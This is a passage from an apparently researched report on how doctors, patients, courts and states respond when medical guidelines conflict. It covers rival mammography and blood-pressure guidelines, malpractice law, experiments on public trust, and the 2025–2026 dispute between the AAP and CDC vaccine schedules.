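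Colleagues also influence doctors' decisions, although the evidence is weaker. In *Scrutinizing screening*, Siedlikowski, Ells and Bartlett (2018) reviewed nine studies of how American and Canadian primary care doctors decide about mammograms. They found that colleagues and the doctors' own specialty organizations were among the influences, and that researchers had paid little attention to how doctors cope with uncertainty.

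Other doctors go by what the patient wants. In *Factors Influencing Primary Care Practitioners' Cancer Screening Recommendations for Older Adults*, Smith, Dodd and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 studies, 29 of them American, of how doctors decide whether to keep screening people aged 65 and over for four cancers. Patient preference was the influence doctors reported most often. Doctors may cite patient preference partly because it is the most respectable reason to give. Grady and Redberg thought it was a poor reason anyway, because patients "usually want what we as physicians tell them is good for them".

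Habit is harder to measure, because a doctor who has not changed course may disagree with the new advice. Some doctors admit to it. One general practitioner interviewed for *Development and implementation of a treatment pathway to reduce coronary angiograms*, a German study of why doctors ignored a new protocol for suspected heart disease, reported having "found my own way" of treating patients. Most of the cardiologists in the study believed they already followed guidelines strictly, and one said the German Society of Cardiology's guidelines made the new protocol useless to them.

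Sometimes doctors blend the conflicting guidelines to suit each patient. For *Family physicians' perspectives on practice guidelines related to cancer control* (2004), Zitzelsberger, Grunfeld and Graham held telephone group interviews with 13 family doctors in Ontario. One called the rival schedules for cervical smears "a dog's breakfast", but the doctors weren't much troubled by them. One saw reliable patients every three years and called patients back sooner if they might not return. Conflicting advice on colorectal cancer left the doctors much less sure what to do.

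Zitzelsberger and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Doctors had used cervical smears for decades with good evidence of benefit, and the guidelines disagreed only about how often to do them. Colorectal screening was new, and the guidelines disagreed about which test to use. A doctor can compromise between screening every year and every three years, but not between two different tests. The doctors also said that having rival guidelines on one topic makes all of them less credible, and they wanted a single guideline from one authority. Only about 5% of the doctors contacted agreed to take part, so those who did were probably unusually interested in guidelines.

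### When the advice itself is unclear

Doctors may also struggle to work out what a single guideline recommends. Nadler, Corrado and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived guideline clarity impacts guideline-concordant care for breast cancer screening*, interviewed 18 primary care doctors around Toronto in 2020. At the time, the Canadian task force recommended against routine mammograms for women of 40 to 49, but said the decision should depend on how a woman weighs the possible benefits and harms. Radiology societies wanted routine screening from 40 or 45. Ontario's public insurance pays for mammograms for women in their forties only if a doctor or nurse practitioner orders them, so the doctor controls access.

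Questions about "the guidelines" confused the doctors so much that the researchers changed the interview to ask about routine practice first and read the recommendation aloud later. The researchers defined following the guideline as assessing a woman's risk of breast cancer and then discussing benefits and harms with her. Many doctors did not realize that the guideline called for either step. One concluded, after several readings, that the message was "just do whatever you have to do". Some confused the criteria for genetic testing with those for mammograms, and did not offer a mammogram to a woman who had not qualified for the genetic test. Others applied advice meant for women at average risk to women who might be at high risk.

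The doctors coped in several of the ways already described. One had read a leading radiologist's attack on the task force and decided to believe her, "sticking with the head of the [City] Hospital". Another was happy to order a mammogram for an anxious patient who had heard that "the Americans do it". A third usually explained the problems with screening but ordered the test if the woman still wanted it, not wanting to have refused someone who later developed cancer.

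Nadler and colleagues distinguish shared decision-making from "deferral to patient preference", in which a doctor orders a mammogram on request without fully discussing its benefits and harms. Doctors in the study did this when they knew little about the harms or regretted an earlier case. The two can look the same in a medical record, but only shared decision-making helps the woman choose. The study included 18 doctors, too few to show how common either practice is, and the interviewer introduced herself as a breast cancer oncologist, which may have made some participants more cautious.

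Much of the standard advice to doctors is, in effect, to let the patient choose. Healio's *'We're well equipped'* (2024) reports an expert's view that individualized care should ultimately guide the decision when guidelines on breast screening conflict. Scheel's team would also have doctors tell patients whether they follow their own society's guideline and how it differs from the others. That seems right, since a woman can hardly make an informed choice if she doesn't know that a gynecologist might have advised her differently.

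### When the organization chooses

Many doctors work for organizations that could choose a guideline for them. MedStar Health, which runs hospitals and a health plan in the Washington, D.C., area, leaves the choice of blood pressure guideline to doctors. Its *Management of Hypertension in Adults Age 18 Years and Older* (2024) instructs them to "use either JNC 8 or ACC/AHA guidelines", acknowledges the controversy, and reproduces both sets of targets.

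The two guidelines differ widely for older people. For a 72-year-old without diabetes or kidney disease, one sets a systolic target of under 150 and the other under 130. If that patient's blood pressure were 145/85, one MedStar doctor could leave the treatment unchanged and another could add a drug, and both would be within policy. The committee scheduled its next review for March 2026, but the cardiologists had replaced the 2017 guideline by then.

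Software can influence which guideline a doctor follows, even where the written policy is neutral. MedStar's electronic record includes a calculator of the patient's 10-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which the cardiologists' guideline requires and JNC 8 does not. Reminders and quality measures also use the ages that one body recommends. Smith and colleagues found that doctors reported reminders as one influence, and quality measures probably matter most where a doctor's income depends partly on them. National statistics also follow one body's guideline. According to MedStar's document, the CDC now uses the cardiologists' 2017 definition of hypertension, so federal figures count a person at 135/85 as having it even if the family doctor disagrees. How much any of this changes what doctors do, compared with their training or their patients' wishes, is not well studied.

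Kachalia and Mello (2013), in *Breast Cancer Screening*, argue that an institution should give patients one consistent message. They describe a radiologist whose results letter tells a woman to return in one year, although the doctor who ordered her mammogram had advised two. Each is following a respected guideline, but the woman may conclude that one of them has made a mistake. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, similarly advises in the Michigan State Medical Society's *Breast Cancer Awareness Month* that all physicians in a group agree on one set of breast screening guidelines. A single policy would spare patients contradictory advice, though it could hide a real disagreement from them unless their doctors mention it.

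### Does following one guideline protect a doctor in court?

Kachalia and Mello, who both trained in law, discuss the case of a healthy 52-year-old woman. When they wrote, the American College of Radiology and the American Cancer Society advised a yearly mammogram for her, while the USPSTF advised one every two years. The bodies also disagreed about whether a doctor should examine her breasts by hand. Any choice her doctor made would go against at least one guideline. If the doctor chose the two-year schedule, a cancer might be found late.

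In a malpractice suit, the court asks how a reasonable practitioner would have acted in the same situation, and often looks at what doctors customarily do. Expert witnesses may cite guidelines, but a guideline alone does not establish the standard of care. Mackey and Liang (2011), in *The Role of Practice Guidelines in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, describe how doctors cite guidelines in their defense and patients cite them as evidence of a breach. The 52-year-old's lawyer could even quote the guideline her doctor followed. The USPSTF wrote that screening every two years gave 70% to 99% of the benefit of yearly screening, which a jury might take as an admission that screening every two years finds fewer cancers.

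Following accepted practice has not always protected doctors from malpractice liability. KevinMD's *Following evidence based guidelines won't protect you from malpractice* (2015) cites *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case in which a patient with glaucoma won against eye doctors who had not tested her earlier, though their profession did not routinely test people of her age. This was only one state's decision, however. Departing from a guideline is not necessarily negligence either. Casebriefs' *Conn v. United States* summarizes a 2012 federal case in which a patient's expert witness relied on guidelines but could not name a specific publication. The judge ruled for the government, and added that naming one would not have helped unless the expert had also said that it set the standard for a minimally competent physician.

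The law may be moving in doctors' favor. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence American courts, has approved its first restatement of malpractice law. It defines reasonable care by the skill and knowledge of competent clinicians in similar circumstances, though juries may sometimes override customary practice that has fallen behind. One provision would let a doctor's compliance with an authoritative and relevant guideline count as *prima facie* evidence of proper care, which is sufficient proof unless the other side rebuts it. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) defends the provision against two lawyers who represent patients. They object that it has no support in case law, is bad policy, and is lopsided, because a patient who shows that a doctor broke a guideline gets no equivalent benefit.

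The lopsidedness matters most when guidelines conflict. If courts adopt the provision, a doctor who followed the USPSTF could offer its guideline as evidence of proper care, but the radiologists' guideline would not carry the same weight for the patient. She could still call a radiologist to testify, and her lawyer could dispute whether the doctor's guideline was authoritative, which the restatement leaves partly open. *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, written for ear, nose and throat surgeons, also reads the new standard to mean that following a guideline is a defense, while departing from one is not necessarily negligence. *Beyond Individual Fault*, a 2026 review of liability in obstetrics, where international guidance on fetal heart monitoring is not uniform, reaches a similar test, under which courts should consider whether the doctor's choice fell outside the range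 of professionally defensible options at the time. A doctor who followed either of two respected guidelines would usually pass. But these are still mostly legal scholars' arguments, and a jury that has just heard from a woman with advanced cancer may see it differently.

The risk of a lawsuit is smaller than doctors tend to fear. Kachalia and Mello cite a study of closed malpractice claims in which most missed or delayed breast cancer diagnoses involved a failure to follow up a lump or an abnormal mammogram, rather than too little screening of healthy women. They advise doctors not to choose the more aggressive guideline just to avoid being sued, since extra tests cause harm and cost money. A doctor should instead explain to the patient that there is more than one right answer, and record the reasons for the recommendation and what they decided together. CMPA, which defends Canadian doctors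 in court, likewise advises them to document their reasons and the patient's consent when they depart from an established guideline.

Kachalia and Mello also suggest "safe harbor" laws, under which a state would protect doctors from liability if they followed an approved guideline. If legislators approved only one mammogram schedule, they would take a side in the dispute for every doctor in the state. If they approved several, a doctor could start screening at 40 or at 50 with equal protection, and patients would still get different advice from different doctors.

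## How do patients respond when experts disagree in public?

A patient who learns that expert panels disagree may become confused, trust experts less, or change their behavior, such as by skipping a test. These reactions do not always occur together, though writers on conflicting guidelines often treat them as one. A woman can be confused about mammograms and still keep her appointment. Researchers also measure "backlash", in which people are more tired of the advice than confused by it. *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers* (Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson, 2021) defines backlash as negative beliefs about recommendations and research.

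Many patients notice the disagreements. *Conflicting health information* (Carpenter, Geryk and colleagues, 2015) collected earlier studies in which roughly 50% to 75% of patients perceived conflicting information about cancer screening guidelines.

### Trust

The best American evidence on trust comes from a national survey the National Cancer Institute ran from March to November 2022. *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust* (Mainous, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analyzed answers from 5,842 adults. The survey asked how often experts' health recommendations seem to conflict, how often they seem to change, and how much respondents would trust cancer information from various sources. The table gives the share of people who trusted each source "some" or "a lot".

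| Source | Experts conflict often | Experts conflict rarely or never | Advice changes often | Advice changes rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government health agencies | 61% | 82% | 68% | 76% |
| Scientists | 83% | 87% | 84% | 86% |

About 95% of people trusted doctors, and neither perception made a significant difference to that. (The paper gives a figure of 99.4% for doctors among people who saw frequent conflict, which is probably a misprint. Its abstract also gives percentages for changing advice that do not match its own table.)

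After Mainous and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, income, education and trust in social media, people who saw little conflict had 2.86 times the odds of trusting government agencies (95% confidence interval 1.96 to 4.15). In the unadjusted percentages, they were about a third more likely to trust the agencies (82% versus 61%), not nearly three times as likely. Those percentages give almost the same odds ratio as the adjusted analysis, so differences in income or education explain very little of the gap.

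Perceived conflict mattered more for trust than perceived change. People who believed that advice rarely changes tended to trust government agencies more (odds ratio 1.55), but this link disappeared once the model also included perceived conflict (0.95, interval 0.62 to 1.46). A guideline body may therefore lose less trust by revising its own advice than by contradicting another body. But the two perceptions overlap so much that one survey can't separate them cleanly.

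The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether distrust or the perception of conflict came first. Someone who already distrusts the government may notice and remember more disagreements. Political loyalties could produce both, especially in 2022, after two years of arguments over COVID-19, and the model did not adjust for them. Respondents did not say which conflicts they had in mind, so the 21-point gap does not measure how much trust the USPSTF loses in a dispute over mammograms.

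Trust in doctors may hold up because most people are thinking of their own doctor, while the experts who disagree are strangers. Vijaykumar and colleagues surveyed 676 British adults about nutrition. People who reported more conflicting advice from health professionals also reported more backlash, while those who reported more conflicting advice from friends and family reported less. The association was weak, and this too was a survey at one point in time, but it is a reason to doubt that patients would be as forgiving if their own doctors contradicted each other.

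### Randomized experiments

Experiments can show whether conflicting advice causes patients' reactions, because the researchers decide who sees the conflict. In 2016, Nagler, Yzer and Rothman randomly assigned 1,474 American women aged 35 to 55 to see a news story about mammograms with no, low, medium or high conflict (*Effects of Media Exposure to Conflicting Information About Mammography*, 2018). More conflict produced more negative emotion, confusion, and backlash toward cancer prevention advice and research. Women also became more ambivalent about mammograms and other cancer screening, although ambivalence leveled off at high levels of conflict. Poorer and richer women reacted similarly. The researchers did not measure whether the women later had mammograms.

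The ambivalence about other cancer tests suggested that the damage might spread, and Nagler's team tested this directly in the summer of 2020. Nagler, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information on Responses*, recruited 2,716 American adults and proceeded in three steps:

1. Everyone saw news stories and social media posts on six health topics, which Syfrah, a website that reproduces the trial's registration, lists as mammograms, prostate testing, vitamin D, carbohydrates, alcohol and breastfeeding. For a random half of the design, the stories and posts featured conflict over the evidence or the advice. The other participants saw the same items without it.
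2. Participants saw a second round within about a month.
3. At least a week later, they rated real advertisements for eating fruit and vegetables, physical activity and colorectal cancer screening, all of which experts broadly recommend.

People who had seen conflicting health information resisted later advertisements more and thought less of the behaviors in them. The University of Minnesota's *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces people's receptivity to messages* (2021) attributes most of this effect to backlash toward health advice and research in general. That explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers assigned people to see conflict but not to feel backlash. A follow-up analysis, *Vulnerability to the Effects of Conflicting Health Information* (Nagler, Vogel and colleagues, 2023), found that neither knowing more about research nor distrusting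 the news protected people from the effect.

Other researchers have found less evidence that backlash against conflicting advice spreads to well-established advice. Newswise reported that in Nagler's earlier nutrition survey of 631 adults, exposure to conflicting news about foods and supplements often led to confusion and backlash, which might make people ignore well-established advice too. Jesch (2023), in *Cascade of confusion*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated the survey with 700 people and reproduced the pattern. But she also found that people who reported seeing more conflicting information were more inclined to follow health recommendations, both established and new. This may be because people who care about their health read more health news.

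Jesch's experiments also had mixed results. In the first, 200 adults read a research brief on the benefits of e-cigarettes, the risks, both or neither. Those who read only about the risks were less confused than everyone else, and the conflicting brief was not unusually confusing. In a later experiment with 700 people, conflicting messages increased confusion, backlash and negative feeling compared with neutral ones, but only marginally lowered people's intention to follow new advice. Overall, confusion and backlash are fairly reliable effects of public disagreement. The evidence that these effects spread to undisputed advice comes mainly from one large experiment, which measured how people rated advertisements, not what they ate or whether they booked a colorectal test.

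### What women said and did after 2009

The USPSTF's downgrade of mammograms for women in their forties gave researchers a real dispute to study. According to Health Imaging, about half of the television coverage in 2009 stressed conflict or controversy. A few months after the downgrade, Allen, Solberg Nes and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 304 women aged 40 to 75 who were patients of the Mayo Clinic (*Patient understanding of the revised USPSTF screening mammogram guidelines*, 2012). Of the 150 who replied, 92% had learned of the new advice from the news media and only 12% from a health care provider.

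Of the women surveyed, 67% said the new guidelines had made them more confused about mammograms. About 41% were more anxious about mammograms, and 40% about their own health. Many did not know what the panel had advised. It had left women in their forties to decide individually, but 29% of respondents thought it advised no screening at that age and 34% weren't sure. Only 27% correctly answered that it advised a mammogram every other year for women over 50.

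Even so, 75% did not expect to change when or how often they had mammograms, 20% were unsure, and 5% (seven women) expected to change. Nearly all of the women already had yearly mammograms, 96% were white, and their clinic supported yearly screening from age 40. Their answers also don't show how much of the effect came from the new advice and how much from the dispute about it. Nagler held focus groups with Somali, Latina and Hmong women in Minnesota and found little awareness of the dispute, according to The Society Pages' *Social Studies*.

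Mammography rates changed much less than patients' feelings did. Semprini, Saulsberry and Olopade (2025), in *Socioeconomic and Geographic Differences in Mammography Trends*, used data on 1.6 million women and found lower rates among those whom the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) no longer advised to have routine mammograms. For women in their forties, the probability of a mammogram within two years fell by 1.1% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.8%), according to AJMC's *How Socioeconomic Factors Shaped Responses to USPSTF Mammography Guidelines*.

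Radiology Business reported similar findings from Sarah Nowak's team. Screening rates fell by 1.3 percentage points among women in their forties, by 1.7 points among women aged 75 and over, and by 0.47 points among women aged 50 to 74, whom the panel still advised to have mammograms. Nowak called the findings "consistent with a harmful spillover effect", as one would expect from the carryover experiment. But the 0.47-point fall was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. If it was real, Semprini and colleagues' estimate is slightly too low, because they used women aged 50 to 74 as their comparison group.

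A Mayo Clinic analysis of almost 8 million women aged 40 to 64 found that mammography among women in their forties fell by 5.72% after the 2009 USPSTF update, or about 54,000 fewer mammograms in a year. Its co-author Nilay Shah told Diagnostic Imaging that a modest effect was consistent with the public resistance and conflicting guidelines that followed. He may be right, but whether a woman gets a mammogram also depends on her doctor and her insurer. Years later, most doctors still recommended mammograms for women in their forties, and Congress had set the downgrade aside for insurance purposes. EE+ POEM Archive's *No change in mammography rates after 2009 USPSTF update* (2025) records a study that found no effect.

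Over a longer period the fall looks larger. *Trends in Mammography Use Among Women Aged 40 to 74 Years* shows the share of women in their forties with a recent mammogram falling from 68.8% in 2010 to 59.2% in 2022. Much of this may come from a change in survey methods in 2011. The adjusted trend, which was not statistically significant, is a fall of 0.95% every two years. That compounds to under 6% over the whole period, compared with a 14% fall in the raw figures. AJMC (2026) calls the 2009 downgrade a likely driver of the decline. It also reports that use among older women fell from 81.3% in 2002 to 77.0% in 2022, which the downgrade explains less easily.

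Canadian women also responded in a limited way. In 2011 the Canadian task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties and recommended one every two to three years for women aged 50 to 74. *Changes in mammography screening in Ontario and Alberta following national guideline dissemination* reports that mammograms among women aged 40 to 74 fell 5% in Ontario, from 556 to 527 per 1,000, and 8% in Alberta, from 465 to 428. Part of each drop came from women over 50 following the advice to be screened less often.

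### The case for disagreeing openly

Some doctors and researchers think the public should see these disagreements. Carpenter, Geryk and colleagues worry about the effects of conflicting information, but they also write that differences of opinion among experts on complex questions are arguably natural, and that revising older findings is a normal part of science. Hiding doubt can also do harm, as the sense of betrayal after the 2009 downgrade showed.

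The way the experiments classify outcomes is also a problem. Nagler's team counts ambivalence about mammograms as undesirable. But whether to have one at 42 is a close decision, so a woman who feels torn may have understood the evidence better than one who is certain. Similarly, a radiologist would consider a small fall in mammograms among women in their forties a harm, but ACP might not. The carryover to colorectal screening is more clearly harmful, because experts agree on that screening and people who ignore their advice are worse off.

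The best evidence that patients can cope with disagreement comes from a study of older women, whom doctors often screen for longer than is useful. In *The effect of conflicting versus consistent messaging on older women's support*, Schoenborn, Gollust and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 3,809 women aged 65 and over to see no messages, consistent messages in favor of stopping mammograms, or a message in favor of continuing followed by one in favor of stopping. The women then rated on a 7-point scale how much they supported stopping for a hypothetical older woman. Average support was 2.68 with no messages, 4.17 with consistent messages and 3.87 with conflicting ones.

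The women who saw both sides kept about 80% of the effect, and few reported confusion, distrust or ambivalence. Nagler was one of the researchers, so the result does not come from a rival camp. It may make open disagreement look slightly less harmful than it is, since the message in favor of stopping always came last. An earlier trial of such messages, *Effect of Messaging on Support for Breast Cancer Screening Cessation*, also found few strong reactions. No more than about 8% of women in any group felt extremely worried and 14% extremely annoyed.

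None of this shows that patients make better decisions when they know that experts disagree. Schoenborn and colleagues measured which way women leaned, not whether the choice suited them. Allen and colleagues cite research in which decision aids improved patients' understanding, but these aids calmly summarize the options and likely outcomes, unlike a public argument. A public argument may instead make people less inclined to look for answers, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Conflicting messages lower people’s desire to share and seek health information* reports.

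The way experts disagree probably matters as much as whether they disagree. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) gave 100 British and American adults estimates from two sources about, for example, how often a new medicine works. In one version, both sources gave the same vague range, 30% to 70%. In the other, one source said 30% and the other 70%. People who saw the contradiction rated the sources as less credible and had weaker preferences about what to do. In a third experiment, the effect on preferences shrank when the researchers offset the loss of credibility. The sources were imaginary bloggers, so the result may not carry over fully to medical panels.

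If it does, two guideline bodies that both admitted they were uncertain about the benefit of a mammogram at 42 would do less damage than two that confidently gave different answers. Researchers in Nagler's field are also testing whether explanation helps. In *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflict*, a 2022 experiment with 1,604 adults, researchers told people how scientific discovery works before showing them conflicting health information. Mainous and colleagues propose that doctors interpret unsettled advice, since patients trust them most. But few of the Mayo patients had heard about the 2009 downgrade from a doctor.

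## What happened when American pediatricians and the CDC published rival vaccine schedules?

From 1995 until 2025, the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the specialty society for doctors who treat children, jointly published a single schedule of the vaccines every child should get and the age for each dose. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases on its list for all children from 17 to 11. Later that month the AAP released its own schedule covering 18 diseases, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous vaccine schedule despite CDC’s changes*. The AAP was already suing the health department, and in March a federal judge blocked the CDC's new schedule.

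### How the shared schedule worked

The federal advice came from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts created in 1964. Brian Murphy, the judge in the AAP's lawsuit, describes its methods in his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A workgroup studied the research on a vaccine's safety and effectiveness and drafted a recommendation, with help from members of medical societies. The full committee of 17 then voted. It used a standard framework for turning evidence into advice, partly to show outsiders which other factors had influenced the vote. A vote did not affect insurance until the CDC director adopted it, according to a court filing quoted in the government's *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026).

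The committee could recommend a vaccine routinely or leave it to shared decision-making. Doctors give a routine vaccine by default to every child of the right age unless there is a medical reason not to, whereas shared decision-making has no default. Before 2025 the CDC had used it for only four vaccines, each time for a specific age group and after working through the framework. One was the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, for adults aged 27 to 45. The committee thought the benefit varied from person to person at those ages and that routine use would cost a lot. Unlike the USPSTF, the committee considers cost.

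### How it broke up

On May 27, 2025, Secretary Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending the COVID-19 vaccine for pregnant women and healthy children. The CDC dropped its recommendation for pregnant women and moved children to shared decision-making. The government does not dispute that it made this change without consulting the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. On June 9, Kennedy dismissed all 17 committee members, and two days later he began naming replacements. He also removed outside medical societies from the committee's workgroups, calling the societies special interest groups.

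The AAP and other medical groups sued in July. On August 19, 2025, the AAP published its own vaccine recommendations. The same day, Kennedy responded on social media that advice diverging from the CDC's list was "not shielded from liability under the 1986 Vaccine Injury Act", which largely protects doctors and manufacturers from lawsuits over vaccine injuries. Whether or not he was right, his warning gave pediatricians a reason to follow the CDC that was unrelated to the medical evidence.

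The new committee then voted to change several recommendations. In September 2025 it moved the COVID-19 vaccine to shared decision-making for adults and children. In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide individually about the hepatitis B vaccine, including the birth dose, if the mother has tested negative for the virus.

The largest change bypassed the committee. On December 5, 2025, President Trump told the health department to compare the American schedule with those of "peer, developed" countries. A month later Jim O'Neill, the acting CDC director, signed a memorandum adopting a new schedule. The heads of the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration and the agency that runs Medicare had recommended it to him, none of whom belonged to the CDC or the committee at the time.

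Both schedules kept 11 diseases on the list for all children: measles, mumps, rubella, polio, whooping cough, tetanus, diphtheria, pneumococcal disease, chickenpox, HPV and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a cause of meningitis. The main differences were:

| Vaccine | AAP, January 2026 | CDC, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis A, hepatitis B, meningococcal disease | All children | High-risk groups, otherwise shared decision-making |
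| Rotavirus, influenza, COVID-19 | All children | Shared decision-making |
| Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) | All children | High-risk groups |
| HPV | Two doses, starting at 9 to 12 | One dose at 11 or 12 |

The AAP's schedule covers 18 diseases and the old federal schedule covered 17, because the CDC had stopped recommending the COVID-19 vaccine for every child. The CDC's schedule also covered 18 in 2024, before that change, so the AAP's list is close to the CDC's own advice of two years earlier.

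### The reasons each side gave

The health department relied mainly on a comparison with 20 other wealthy nations, summarized in *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026). It found that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of them but did not have higher vaccination rates. Denmark, at the low end, vaccinated children against 10 diseases. Many of these countries rely on trust and education instead of mandates. The department also noted that Americans' trust in health care institutions fell between 2020 and 2024 as childhood vaccination rates also fell, and argued that a shorter schedule would restore confidence. It called for more research, including placebo-controlled trials.

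The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, defended the older advice by saying that pediatricians time each vaccine based on when a child's immune system responds best and when the child is most vulnerable to the disease, according to IBTimes UK's *Doctors, Lawmakers Blast Trump's Childhood Vaccine Overhaul as 'Dangerous' and 'Deeply Concerning'*. Fierce Pharma's *Trump signs executive order to overhaul pediatric vaccine recommendations* reports that the AAP also describes its recommendations as tailored to children living in the United States.

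An international comparison can show that American advice was unusual, but not that it was wrong. Whether American children should routinely get the rotavirus vaccine depends on how many of them would otherwise fall seriously ill and on how safe the vaccine is, and Danish policy doesn't settle either question. The department's argument about trust has a similar gap, because countries with shorter schedules and high vaccination rates differ from the United States in many other ways, including their health systems. The department also did not follow its own standard strictly. According to its *Fact Sheet*, there was international consensus on 10 of the 11 diseases, and the department added chickenpox.

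KFF, a health policy research organization, concluded in *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* that the new schedule made the United States an outlier in the other direction, for routinely recommending so few vaccines. The schedule covered 11 diseases, only one more than Denmark's. If being out of line with other countries was a reason to change the old schedule, it was also a reason not to adopt the new one.

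The CDC has a better scientific case on HPV. Several recent studies found that one dose protects as well as two, although no manufacturer has a license for a single-dose schedule in the United States. The AAP prefers to start earlier because younger immune systems produce more antibodies. Two panels could reasonably disagree about this after reading the same studies, as the USPSTF and the radiologists do about how often women should get mammograms.

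Critics of the AAP point to its funding. Kennedy called the AAP's list "corporate-friendly", and The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* lists Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi among the AAP's donors. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, owns The Defender and is suing the AAP. The money justifies scrutiny, but it explains little of the split, since the AAP mostly kept to advice that the CDC also gave until 2025.

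### Who followed which schedule

Most of organized medicine sided with the AAP. A dozen medical groups endorsed its schedule, and the Los Angeles Times called it "far and away" the version most practitioners preferred, but cited no survey. In July 2026, *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026) reported that some pediatricians were steering patients away from the CDC's website and toward other sites, including their own. After the President endorsed the shorter list in August, Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, told parents to listen to their child's pediatrician instead, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Critics slam Trump's vaccine order*.

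States had to choose too, because they decide which vaccines children need to attend school. California's public health department recommended the AAP schedule. KFF counted 28 states that differed from the federal schedule by January 20, 2026, just 15 days after the CDC changed it. The speed suggests many had begun to move away from the CDC's advice in 2025. In February the attorneys general of 14 states filed their own lawsuit against the federal changes, and New York joined it in the autumn.

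### What happened to insurance and free vaccines

The department promised that families would lose no coverage, since insurers must pay in full for vaccines in all three of its categories: those for all children, those for high-risk groups and those left to shared decision-making. A parent who wanted the rotavirus vaccine could still get it free. Extra doses, however, might not be covered. Once the CDC advised a single HPV dose, a family that followed the AAP could have to pay for another, and KFF puts the commercial price at more than $300 a dose.

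Insurers largely removed that risk. They pledged to cover everything on the previous schedule through the end of 2026, and their trade group, AHIP, later extended the pledge to the end of 2027, according to the consumer site Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. The pledge is voluntary, but eight states had passed their own coverage requirements by December 2025. State laws do not apply to employers that insure their workers themselves, and those plans cover about two thirds of people with job-based insurance.

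Low-income families depend more directly on the federal government for vaccines. Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.’s Changes to Vaccine Schedule, Advisers Paused by Judge* explains that the committee's votes help determine which vaccines the government provides free to some children. The federal Vaccines for Children program buys these vaccines, mainly for children who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Insurers' pledges don't help the uninsured children. CIDRAP's *CDC inaction delays COVID shots for low-income children* reported a delay in 2026.

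### The March 2026 ruling

On March 16, 2026, Murphy granted much of what the AAP and its partners had asked for. He concluded that they would probably succeed in showing that the January schedule and the new committee violated federal administrative law. The department had changed the schedule without the committee, and Kennedy had replaced the committee's members without the screening that earlier appointees went through. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such panels to be balanced, and Murphy called some of the appointees "distinctly unqualified" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

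Murphy suspended the January schedule, the new committee's votes and the appointments of 13 of its then 15 members while the case continues. This put most of the old schedule back in force. It is unclear whether he also reversed Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines. The medical groups said he had in a statement published by the American College of Physicians, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). Neither the government's motion nor the law firm Groom's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* lists the order among the things he suspended. If the order still stands, the CDC's advice on COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children continues to differ from the AAP's.

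Murphy ruled on procedure and did not decide whether every child needs a hepatitis A vaccine. The department could lawfully adopt the shorter schedule if a properly constituted committee reviewed the evidence and the CDC director then accepted its advice.

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointees, not the parts of the ruling that restored the old schedule. At a hearing on October 6, Justice Department lawyer Matthew Zorn argued that the order had stopped the committee from meeting, because a court might block any new members too. The appeals judges seemed somewhat sympathetic. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained the legal basis for blocking the appointees, and that it was hard to tell what harm the order was meant to prevent.

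Kennedy's defenders argue that he had precedent for replacing the committee. In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Robert Malone, whom Kennedy appointed to the committee in 2025, and Jill Glasspool Malone note that the Biden administration dismissed two scientific panels at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021, and that a federal court rejected a claim that the new panels were unbalanced. They also question whether a private medical association has the right to sue over who advises the government. The 2021 case shows that a new administration may replace its advisers, but it does not justify the January schedule, because the department changed those recommendations without consulting even the advisers Kennedy had chosen.

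### From the ruling to December 2026

Trump has tried to revive the shorter schedule by executive order. On May 29 he signed an order directing the CDC to align its advice with the January assessment, as CBS News reported in *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. On August 10 he signed another, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), which sets out the same 11 diseases and the same three categories. In it he also:

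- recommends separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines in place of the combined shot, once manufacturers sell them in the United States, and separate visits for all childhood vaccines as far as possible
- advises states to consider changing their school vaccination requirements
- tells the Attorney General to support legal challenges to state laws that conflict with parents' rights or religious freedom
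- gives a federal task force 90 days to present plans for single vaccines and for changes to the timing of the schedule.

The August order did not change the official schedule. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) explained to reporters that only the CDC director can do that, after an open meeting of the committee. But a parent who heard the President announce new recommendations could easily think he had changed it. Three lists were now in circulation: the AAP's, the CDC's restored schedule and the President's.

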